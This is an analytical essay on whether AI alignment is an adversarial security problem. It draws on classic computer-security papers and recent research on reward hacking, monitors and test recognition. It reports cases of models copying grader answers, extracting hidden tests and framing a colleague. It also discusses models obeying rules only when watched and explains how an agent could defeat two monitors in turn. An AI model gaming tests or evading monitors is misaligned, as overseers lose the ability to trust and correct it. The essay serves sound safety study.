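According to the entry on the principle, nobody knows how to implement it. The entry's example is a shutdown button. An AI whose goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it's switched off, so it has a reason to resist. If its designers make it value the button's existence, it will keep the button but prevent anyone from pressing it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it will try to stop people from wanting to press the button. If they make it want to shut down after the button is pressed, it may first build a helper to finish the job. And they can't easily keep it ignorant of the button, since an accurate picture of the world includes the button.

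These are failures of agents that pursue an explicitly written goal as far as they can. Pope is optimistic about models that learn their values from examples, and the shutdown problem doesn't show that such models would fail in the same way.

### Christiano on attackers and alignment

Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, argues in *Control and security* that many problems of controlling AI will show up first as security problems. If a model would behave badly in some rare situation, an attacker has a motive to create that situation. Likewise, a gap between the model's values and ours is most likely to cause trouble in circumstances that somebody has deliberately arranged. On this view, hostile users will expose many flaws in a model's aims before the model acts on them unprompted, and work on security helps with alignment and vice versa.

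Christiano's readers raised doubts about how far the overlap extends. One worried that focusing on it would draw attention away from problems with no close counterpart in practical security, such as working out in detail what people value. Wei Dai questioned whether anyone could meet Christiano's standard, which was to withstand any adversary no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could support. Dai knew of two ways to secure a system. One was to prove it secure, but that would require a formal definition of the standard, which seemed very hard to write. The other was to find the flaws first, but that would fail against an adversary even slightly better at finding them. Christiano replied that the only plausible candidate was adversarial training, in which a "red team" searches for inputs that make the model fail so that developers can train it on them, but Dai remained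 unconvinced.

Another reader described a failure that no red team could provoke. A model might behave well until it sees two different files with the same hash. Such pairs are extremely hard to find if the hash function is good, so neither attackers nor testers could produce one to trigger the failure. The reader suggested treating such a model as having a privileged position in choosing when to fail. A more ordinary example would be a model that waited for convincing evidence that some future event had happened. Testing against hostile users would therefore find many of a model's flaws, but it could miss the ones a scheming model would want to keep.

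### A future adversary and a present choice

Pope is right that a future misaligned AI can't interfere with today's research. But a programmer hashes her users' passwords before anyone attacks, because hashing them after a theft would be no help. The commenter's argument has the same structure, and it applies even if there is no opponent yet, as long as a choice made now will be hard to reverse.

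The comparison is imperfect because thieves exist whatever the programmer does, whereas a misaligned AI exists only if its developers' work goes wrong. How much preparation is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely the developers are to fail and how much damage a failure would do, which leads back to the unresolved question about the target.

As a compromise, the critic on Arbital suggested adopting the security mindset later, once researchers understood which alignment approaches could work at all. Some proposals would fail for plainer reasons, such as making an AI a hundred times more expensive to run, and the critic preferred to solve those problems first. The critic guessed that the same order would have suited early cryptography. This is reasonable advice for choosing research topics, but it is much less useful to a company about to give a capable agent access to its computers.

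### Does the argument assume that models have goals?

Sceptics can fairly object that the argument applies conclusions about systems like AIXI and the coffee-fetching agent to language models. Those systems have goals by definition, whereas a language model begins by learning to predict text. Barnett and colleagues complain more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on theory and analogy instead of evidence.

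*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* weakens the objection by defining "caring" in a behaviourist sense: an agent cares about an outcome if it can steer events towards it over a long time, despite surprises. By this standard, an agent that gets a shipment delivered on time despite a strike and a storm has a goal, whatever is happening inside it. The definition fits agents that carry out long tasks far better than it fits a chatbot answering one question.

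It doesn't show that the goal is bad. The same essay separately predicts that trained minds will care about odd correlates of the training signal rather than what their developers trained them to care about. Ice cream is an analogy for that prediction, but establishing it would take evidence from trained models.

Another of Pope's commenters argued, from fewer assumptions, that a language model acting as a long-term agent with a persistent goal would have an incentive to jailbreak itself. Getting around its rules would be useful whenever they forbid an effective way to reach the goal, even if its operator assigned that goal.

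### Three claims about the model

People who call the model a threat can mean at least three things. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its payment system but forbids it to open customer records.

One claim is that the model has *hostile goals*. On this view, the agent copies the records for a purpose of its own and hides what it did. To establish this, researchers would need to find the model pursuing the same unwanted aim across different tasks, including tasks where the aim doesn't help. Yudkowsky expects something like hostile goals in sufficiently capable systems built with current methods.

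Another is that the model *oversteps*. It opens the records only because doing so makes the repair quicker. Researchers can test for this by changing whether the forbidden step helps. An agent that is blocked by an access control and looks for another way in is searching for weaknesses and adapting to defences. That makes it an adversary to those defences, even though it doesn't intend to harm its operator.

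In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano explained intent alignment as the idea that an AI should be trying to do what people want. An agent with hostile goals clearly fails this standard, but one that oversteps is harder to classify, because it is trying to finish the job its operator gave it while ignoring something else the operator wanted.

The most modest claim is that the developer doesn't have good enough evidence to rule out either kind of behaviour. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), which compares AI safety with cybersecurity, gives one reason: "an attacker or rogue model" can behave differently in a test and in real use. The claim can be true even of a model that has done nothing wrong and never will, but it is still enough to justify treating the model as an untrusted component.

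The claim is also very easy to make, since nobody can rule out every kind of misbehaviour in a complicated system. To be useful, it needs an account of what the model could reach and damage. A developer who can't rule out misbehaviour in a program that sorts holiday photographs may reasonably do nothing, but the same uncertainty about an agent that holds the company's passwords is a good reason to take some of them away.

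## The case that security principles do not depend on intelligence

Security engineers were restricting the privileges of programs they couldn't vouch for long before any program could hold a conversation. A third position in the dispute between Pope and his critics is based on that practice. On this view, engineers distrust a component because they can't be sure what it will do. It might misbehave because it has a bug, because someone tricked it, or because it has a plan of its own, and the same precautions limit the damage in each case. The classic papers of computer security support this position well, though some of them also contain the best objection to it.

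### Limits that work whatever the motive

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed eight design principles for shared computers. One is least privilege, which they wrote primarily limits the damage from an accident or error, and also makes improper uses of a privilege less likely. In their airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but he can't print a list of everyone who has booked. The airline needn't suspect him of anything to set this limit, because it wants the right manager to review any police request for such a list.

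Saltzer and Schroeder's case for refusing access unless a rule grants it also rests on the fact that designers make mistakes. If a designer forgets to grant access to someone who needs it, that person complains and the designer corrects the rule. If the designer instead lists the people to keep out and forgets one, nobody may notice. They also recommend mechanisms that require two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" can expose the protected information.

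The history of computer hardware also suggests that protection need not depend on motive. A base-and-bound register confines a program to the memory between two addresses. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, John McCarthy at MIT proposed it in the late 1950s as part of the memory protection that would let several people share one machine. IBM developed it, apparently independently, so that one machine could run several programs reliably. The register stops a program from reading another program's memory, whether the programmer intended to spy or made an arithmetic error.

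Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. A tax calculator, for example, might secretly send the customer's income to the program's owner. Lampson wanted to confine "an arbitrary program" so that it couldn't leak the data, though he did not promise that a confined program would still do its job. He described confinement as a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not as a property of the program itself, so a customer can impose it without knowing how the program works.

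But Lampson's list of possible leaks shows that he had a cunning owner in mind. The program could write the data to a file that the owner reads later, or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also alternate between calculating and reading from the disk, so that another program could decode the message from changes in the computer's speed. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, meaning a route that nobody intended for communication. A bug might write a customer's income to the wrong file, but it is unlikely to encode it in disk activity. Devising that scheme takes intelligence, even though the program needs none to carry it out.

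### Harm without a culprit

A program can also do harm when its code has no flaw and nobody wrote it to deceive. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, which translated programmers' code into a form the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with the output.

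Hardy argues that the code for writing the output was correct when written, and became wrong when the company added the permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

Better checks on file names would not have solved the problem, because users sometimes had good reasons to name files in other directories, and a list of forbidden files would have needed revising whenever the company created a new sensitive file. Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The company would give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the output file. A user without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it. Hardy doesn't say whether the user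 meant to destroy the records, but the solution works either way.

Young and Leveson's *Systems thinking for safety and security* turns this disregard for who causes a loss into a general principle. It argues that the basic challenge for security professionals is to prevent losses, which safety professionals also try to do. Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* therefore counts both inadvertent and intentional losses as accidents, which removes Lin and colleagues' distinction between safety and security.

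Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that, combined with worst-case conditions around the system, will lead to a loss. At Tymshare, the hazard was that the compiler could overwrite the billing file with output meant for a user's file. The worst-case condition was that somebody would type the billing file's name. An engineer could have found and removed this hazard without guessing who would type the name or why.

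Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, distinguishes both safety and security from reliability. Tymshare's compiler was reliable, since it wrote its output exactly where the user told it to. AI developers often measure how reliably a model completes its tasks, but a model could score well on that measure while holding permissions that make a disaster possible.

### Parts that may do anything

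*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) makes no assumption about why part of a system misbehaves or what it will do. Engineers often make a computer reliable by having several processors do the same calculation and taking a majority vote. This works only if the healthy processors start from the same input, but a faulty sensor may send 0 to one processor and 1 to another. The paper describes the problem as one of generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by exchanging messages. Some of the generals are traitors, who may do anything. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if their commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

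Three generals can't coordinate reliably if one is a traitor. Suppose a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant claims to have heard "retreat". The loyal lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. Since the commander may be loyal, the lieutenant has to attack. But if the commander is the traitor and told the other lieutenant to retreat, that lieutenant has to obey for the same reason, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

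A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard from the commander, and each follows the majority of his three reports. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports. In general, tolerating *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, unless the generals can sign their messages with signatures that traitors can't forge.

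A "traitor" in a real computer may be just a cracked chip. The proof allows the faulty parts to do anything, so it covers both a chip that fails at random and one that a saboteur controls, however intelligent the saboteur is. This is the best support in the classic literature for the third position.

However, the guarantee holds only if the number of faulty parts stays within a limit. That assumption is reasonable for chips that wear out separately. It is much less reasonable for ten copies of one AI model, which would share its flaws, so all the copies voting might be faulty at once.

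### Assuming that a language model will misbehave

Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, applies this tradition to language models in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (working draft, 26 July 2026). He reports that current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. He says this applies even without an attacker, because current models are so unpredictable.

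Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so it mostly behaves predictably in normal use. Developers train a model rather than writing its rules, and it may respond unexpectedly even to an input that closely resembles its training examples. It may also give different answers to the same prompt. A model that behaves well in testing may therefore still misbehave afterwards.

Rescorla thinks accidents and attacks both stem from this unpredictability, and that the distinction between them isn't always clear. For example, a user whose innocent request is refused by a chatbot may try again, claiming he'll lose his job if it doesn't help. He is working around the chatbot's restrictions, as someone attempting a jailbreak would, but he may not know what those restrictions are.

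An agent might harm its operator because the model or its supplier is malicious, because the model makes a mistake or receives poor instructions, or because an outsider feeds it malicious text. Rescorla recommends planning for all of these by treating the model as "maximally malicious". Under that assumption, the damage an agent can do depends mainly on what it has the power to do. He doesn't claim that models are malicious, and one of his examples, in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety, was apparently an accident.

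This advice is practical because a model acts by producing text that requests an action, such as deleting a message or sending a payment. An ordinary program around the model, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, then carries out the action. Limits in the wrapper apply whatever text the model produces. Suppose the wrapper for a shop's agent allows at most 200 refunds a day of at most £50 each. The shop can't lose more than £10,000 a day in refunds, whether the model has misread the returns policy, obeyed a stranger's email or deliberately tried to harm the business. The owner can work out this limit without estimating how likely any of these is.

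But limits on a model's actions don't make its answers right. Rescorla describes research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give a positive review. Restricting the reviewer's access to files and email wouldn't help, because writing the review is its job. Lampson had noticed the same problem with confinement. A tax program might keep a customer's data secret and still get his tax wrong, and Lampson knew of no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He noted that the customer could at least use the wrong output as evidence in a claim against the program's owner. An editor who receives a flattering review, though, may not realise anything is wrong with it. Developers still rely heavily on training, Pope's subject, for the quality of a model's judgements.

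Hardy's solution also transfers only in part. His compiler had separate steps for writing statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach a different token to each. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is meant to process as a single stream, and no known method reliably prevents it from confusing the two, which is the weakness that prompt injection exploits. Tokens can restrict which files an agent can change, but they can't ensure that it uses each token for the purpose its user intended.

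Rescorla's phrase "best practice" may suggest more agreement than exists. The same draft says that best practices for agents are still developing rapidly and that reaching acceptable safety will take years. The draft is better evidence of what an experienced security engineer recommends than of what most companies do.

### What an intelligent opponent changes

The strongest reply to the third position is that intelligence changes which defences are good enough. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, discuss the protocols that computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. A typical protocol involves only two to five messages, yet people routinely find bugs in well-known protocols years after publication. Anderson and Needham blame a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. They compare the designer's task to programming a computer that gives wrong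 answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment", unlike a worn-out chip, whose errors aren't timed to cause harm.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew a similar distinction in a footnote. A designer can make it as unlikely as she wants that someone will bypass a mechanism by accident, but the mechanism has little value against a systematic attack if people can also bypass it on purpose. For example, a confirmation prompt before deleting a file will prevent many slips but won't stop a vandal. Least privilege may be a sensible rule against both, but a barrier designed only for slips may be useless against the vandal.

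Lamport and colleagues' proof covers any behaviour by a traitor, but they still had to consider the traitor's intelligence when they turned to signatures. For random faults, they suggested computing each signature by multiplying the message, written as a number, by a secret odd number and taking the remainder after division by *P*, a power of two. A faulty processor that doesn't hold the secret number has a 1 in *P* chance of producing the right signature, which is negligible if *P* is large.

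An opponent who can do arithmetic can forge signatures without relying on luck. Suppose *P* is 16 and the secret number is 5, so the message 3 gets the signature 15. Anyone who sees both can look for a number below 16 that, when multiplied by 3 and divided by 16, leaves a remainder of 15. The only such number is 5, and the opponent can now sign any message. A larger *P* wouldn't help much, because a computer can solve the same problem with enormous numbers almost instantly. Lamport and colleagues said that designing signatures becomes a cryptography problem when the opponent is a "malicious intelligence."

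Layered defences have a similar weakness. Suppose two monitors check an agent's actions and each misses 1 per cent of the harmful ones. If they fail independently, both will miss 1 harmful action in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If they share a flaw, they could miss exactly the same actions, or 1 in 100, which is no better than using one monitor. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their misses would raise the joint rate to about 11 in 10,000.

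All these figures rest on the assumption that harmful actions are independent of what the monitors can catch. But an opponent looks for a flaw the monitors share and, after finding it, can use it every time. The operator then needs to know whether such a flaw exists and how long it would take to find, neither of which can be learned from an average failure rate.

Independent monitors can also give an opponent useful clues. An opponent trying actions at random would need 10,000 attempts on average to get one past both monitors. But if it can see which monitor stopped it, and can change what one monitor looks at without affecting the other, it could defeat the first in about 100 attempts and the second in about 100 more. The timing attack on Yudkowsky's fortress worked the same way.

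An operator can't learn from tests on a model's ordinary mistakes how well the monitors would work if the model behaved like an opponent, though none of this shows that it will.

The third position partly answers this objection. The limit on the shop's refunds doesn't depend on a failure rate, so a cunning model can't lose the shop more in refunds than a careless one. Such defences are the closest practical equivalent of the generals' proof, but they hold only if the wrapper has no bugs and the designer has considered every route to the money. Lampson could list only the leaks he had thought of, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. An intelligent program might find a leak he missed that a careless one would probably never stumble on.

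### What distrust costs

If treating the model as malicious took no extra resources, every operator could do it and there would be little left to argue about. Lamport and colleagues concluded that protection against arbitrary faults seems to inherently require a lot of resources. The final round of their method takes 6 messages for four generals and one traitor, 120 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,024 for ten generals and three traitors. The only way they saw to reduce the resources needed was to make assumptions about how the parts might fail. For example, engineers often assume that a broken computer will stop responding but will never give a wrong answer.

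Lampson found the same kind of trade-off. Blocking every covert channel might mean slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity to hide its signals. He suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might prefer to limit its rate, which would use fewer resources. Whether a limit is low enough depends on what the customer needs to protect. At one bit per second, a program would need about 250 years to leak a gigabyte of medical records, but just over four minutes to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

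How strong a barrier needs to be also depends on what the opponent can do. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That might be enough against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second could try them all in under half a second. To judge whether a barrier will hold against a model, an operator therefore needs to know how capable the model is, even if its motives don't matter.

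A major drawback of restricting an AI agent is that it becomes less useful. Rescorla points out that the powers that make an agent useful also make it dangerous. For example, denying an agent access to its owner's credit card stops it from running up debts, but also from booking her flights.

The third position shows that a developer can justify distrusting a model without a theory of its mind. Even if Pope is right that training involves no adversary, a company that uses the model still has to worry about accidents and confused deputies. But this argument is about deployment, and it doesn't settle whether training can give a model good values.

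It also leaves open how far precautions against an AI agent should go. A company that expects only random mistakes from its agent might reasonably rely on two cheap monitors and some spot checks. If the agent might look for gaps in its controls, the company needs monitors with different weaknesses, or strict limits that make the agent less useful. Choosing between these approaches requires evidence about how models fail, including whether they search for ways around their controls.

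## Does training create adversarial pressure without an adversary?

Pope's case depends on his claim that training a model does not work against its developers. Nobody in the dispute thinks gradient descent has intentions, but according to MIRI's dialogue, selection can be dangerous without them. Researchers can measure whether selection causes problems without an opponent.

### How a search finds errors in a score

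In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the scorer runs ten tests. One attempt happens to return the ten expected answers without sorting anything. It scores as well as a program that does sort, so the algorithm reinforces it just as strongly. If a task is too hard for any honest attempt to pass, hard-coding the answers is the only behaviour that scores well, and after enough rounds the model may do it almost every time. This can happen without anyone looking for a flaw in the tests, because the model's attempts vary and the algorithm reinforces the ones that score well.

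*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured a milder form of this effect. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

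They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model's weights. To measure how far either method had moved the model's answers from where they began, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If *d* is its square root, these formulas fit the gold score *R*:

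Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Both formulas describe a curve that rises, peaks and falls. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The proxy's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

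Some of the gap between the two scores is luck. If the proxy's errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers, and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 4 points above the mean will, on average, be only 2 points better than the mean. Errors of this kind would make optimisation help less than it appears to, but would never make it harmful. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on comparisons that longer answers tended to win may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

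Two of Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the language model wasn't searching for flaws in the proxy. The gold score of a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) peaked at almost the same distance as that of a model with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same size. A larger model should have been better at finding flaws, though they compared only two sizes. They also calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that training a new proxy on fresh feedback at each of *k* stages would add β*d* log *k* to the final score. On that calculation, corrections remain useful, as Pope would expect. But they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

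*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as a stand-in for true quality.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. It finds that the improvement grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 41 per cent. The theory treats training as choosing among random numbers with the help of limited, sometimes noisy comparisons. It includes no adversary, yet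 it closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. This is good evidence that an adversary isn't needed to explain the limits on optimising a flawed score.

### Wishing the learner were weaker

One argument, made on an alignment research forum, is that training a strong learner is adversarial even if the learner has no hostile aims. A safety assumption is either true or false, and nobody can break it by force as they could a lock. The developer is safe if all her assumptions are true. But the learner's job is to find out what is true, so if one assumption is false, a better learner is more likely to run into the mistake. She would then be safer with a weaker learner, and in this argument that conflict between her safety and the learner's ability is what makes the situation adversarial.

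Its main example is a model that writes software too advanced for its developers to check fully. They reward performance and deduct points for the security holes they find, so they give full marks to a fast program with a hole they can't detect. The deductions get rid of the holes they can see, but any undetected hole that improves performance becomes more common, so the developers unintentionally train the model to get insecure code past them.

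A reader objected that false assumptions also cause disasters in systems that understand nothing, such as nuclear reactors, and that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. The reply was that the important assumptions concern the learner itself, such as the assumption that training on a short-term task won't produce long-term planning.

The reactor example shows a weakness in the argument. An engineer who learns that a bridge is weaker than its rating will wish the lorries on it were lighter, but the lorries are not her adversaries. Wishing a system were weaker shows only that the design is fragile, not that the system searches and adapts as an adversary does.

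Training searches for weaknesses because it pulls the policy towards any error that scores well, whereas a lorry crossing a bridge isn't drawn to the weakest beam. Whether training also adapts to a defence depends on whether that defence affects the score. If the developer repairs a faulty test, training may settle on another trick that still works. If she adds a monitor and deducts points for whatever it reports, behaviour that escapes the monitor will score better than behaviour it catches. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers did this with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning. The model behaved better under light optimisation, but under heavy optimisation it went on cheating and its reasoning stopped revealing this.

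Training doesn't adapt to a monitor that has no effect on the score, either directly or through the developer's later decisions, whereas a fraudster would try to get around it anyway. Pope is therefore right that the learning algorithm never changes to defeat a developer, but the policy it trains can change in ways that defeat any safeguard she has made part of the reward. This conclusion is narrower than the forum argument's, and it gives her a practical reason to keep some checks out of training.

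### Reward hacking in recent models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that they could do honestly but that also offered shortcuts. One task was to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a grader's file that listed the answers and copied them, finishing in two steps. Models took such shortcuts in anywhere from zero per cent of runs, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

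R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining but then learned mainly from examples, and it took shortcuts in only 0.6 per cent of runs. This is what we'd expect if reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

Thaman also removed some of the shortcuts, for instance by denying the models access to the grader's files. This cut the hacking rate by 88 per cent without reducing the models' success at the tasks. The result supports Pope, because a determined opponent would have looked for other ways in. But Thaman tested finished models that had not been trained further in the repaired environment, so training had no chance to select for ways around the repairs.

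METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests.

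| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, while the highest is more than twenty times greater. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, and its test doesn't show which part of OpenAI's training was responsible for the cheating. Still, reward hacking remained common enough in a leading 2026 model to make a major measurement unusable.

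Other results vary widely. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted flaws in 21 text games and found that a model's hacking rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty programming tasks and found that more of the models tended to try to cheat on the harder tasks. It also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that Anthropic had resolved the reward hacking that users reported in early Claude models.

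This cheating looks more like a response to particular pressures than a sign of general hostility. Models cheat more when honest work fails and there is a flaw they can exploit. But models under pressure can do serious harm without being hostile, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how a test would score them.

### When the cheating spreads

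Reward hacking is harder to manage if it leads to misbehavior outside the flawed tasks. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack in its own training environments also became misaligned more broadly. Outsiders couldn't examine those environments or the models' weights, so Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the result with four open models.

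Golechha and colleagues used hard programming problems with three deliberate loopholes, such as ending the program before the tests could run. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. They misbehaved much less consistently in other tasks. In one test, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Among the runs that the researchers singled out as most misaligned in the version with instructions, the model did this in 4 to 27 per cent of trials. In another version, where the models had learned about the loopholes from specially written documents, one run reached 65 per cent. But a comparison model trained without loopholes had also drifted towards misbehaviour, so learning to use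 the loopholes may not explain all of that figure.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer link between hacking and misalignment. They trained the open model Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that a correct program would fail. Measured misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. They then repeated the training with an instruction that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to hack, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

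The same trick therefore had different effects depending on how the instructions described it. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to cheat against its instructions also learns to behave like the sort of character who cheats. If so, training can make a model more like an adversary even though no adversary is involved.

Changing the description is not yet a reliable remedy. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it. They also tried using about 56,000 artificial documents to teach the model the more favourable view of hacking beforehand. The model endorsed that view even when challenged, but once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

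### Rules that apply only when someone is watching

Training can penalise only detected violations. Baum and colleagues argue that it therefore can't favour a model that always obeys a rule over one that obeys only when a violation would be detected. Their example is an agent that negotiates deals by email and must never disclose private messages.

Suppose there are 100 training episodes in which only a disclosure would close the deal, and reviewers would notice it in 90 of them. A closed deal earns 1 point and a noticed disclosure loses 5. An agent that always discloses scores 100 − 450 = −350. One that never discloses scores 0, and one that discloses only in the 10 episodes where reviewers wouldn't notice scores 10. Raising the penalty to 50 points would lower the first agent's score to −4,400, but the selective agent would still score 10 because reviewers never notice its disclosures.

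The selective agent's advantage depends on knowing which episodes are unwatched. If it can't tell, each disclosure earns an average of 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 points, so it scores highest by always obeying the rule. This makes unpredictable checks valuable. Baum and colleagues accept that random audits help, but point out that they only impose an expected penalty on disobedience. In this example the penalty averages 4.5 points, so a deal that earned more than that would justify the risk.

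The argument doesn't require the model to have secret goals, so it is harder for Pope to dismiss than the inner optimiser he rejected. But it shows only which way training pushes. Baum and colleagues don't claim that any particular model has learned to be selective, and they acknowledge that a bias towards simple policies would favour a rule without exceptions.

They go too far when they say that gains in obedience should count as gains in selective obedience until someone rules out test recognition as the cause. They also argue that behavioural tests can never settle the matter, because a model being tested is by definition being observed. A developer who accepted both claims could never be reassured by a model's good behaviour, which is the complaint Barnett and colleagues made about Yudkowsky's theory. The weight this worry deserves depends on how well models can tell when they are being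 observed.

### Whether models can recognise a test

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched six open models for a pattern of internal activity that separates test questions from ordinary users' messages. Given a random test question and a random user message, the pattern at each model's best layer correctly distinguished the two more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers did not mention being tested, and the internal pattern poorly predicted which answers did.

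Heidari and colleagues also followed two Olmo models through training. In the larger one, the share of answers that showed any sign of recognising a test rose from 0.9 per cent after pretraining to 6.1 per cent at the end. The internal distinction already existed after pretraining, so reinforcement learning can't be its only source. Test questions also differ from users' messages in subject and style, so a model could separate them without any notion of a test.

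Researchers disagree about whether larger models are better at recognising when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that this ability increased regularly with size across four model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found different patterns in different families, and only a partial effect on behaviour.

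Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI as stronger evidence that training can increase a model's recognition of tests. In an experimental run that trained a model only for capability, recognition rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. After OpenAI's o3 was trained against covert rule-breaking in the same study, its rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent, while the rate at which it mentioned being tested rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent.

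If those rates cover the same runs, the extra 2.2 points of stated recognition can't explain most of the 12.6-point fall. But Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that models may recognize far more than they state, at least in the open models they examined. The improvement in o3 could be largely real or largely a result of unspoken recognition, and these figures can't show which.

### What passing a test is worth

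Suppose a developer could run her training process 1,000 times and 100 of the resulting models would be bad. She has a test that catches 80 per cent of bad models and passes every good one. It rejects 80 models, so 20 of the 920 that pass are bad, or 2.2 per cent. Now suppose the bad models often recognise the test and behave well during it, so it catches only 10 per cent of them. Then 90 of the 990 that pass are bad, or 9.1 per cent, which is hardly better than the 10 per cent she would face with no test.

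The second case looks better to her because only 10 models fail instead of 80, and she might conclude that her training had improved. METR made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

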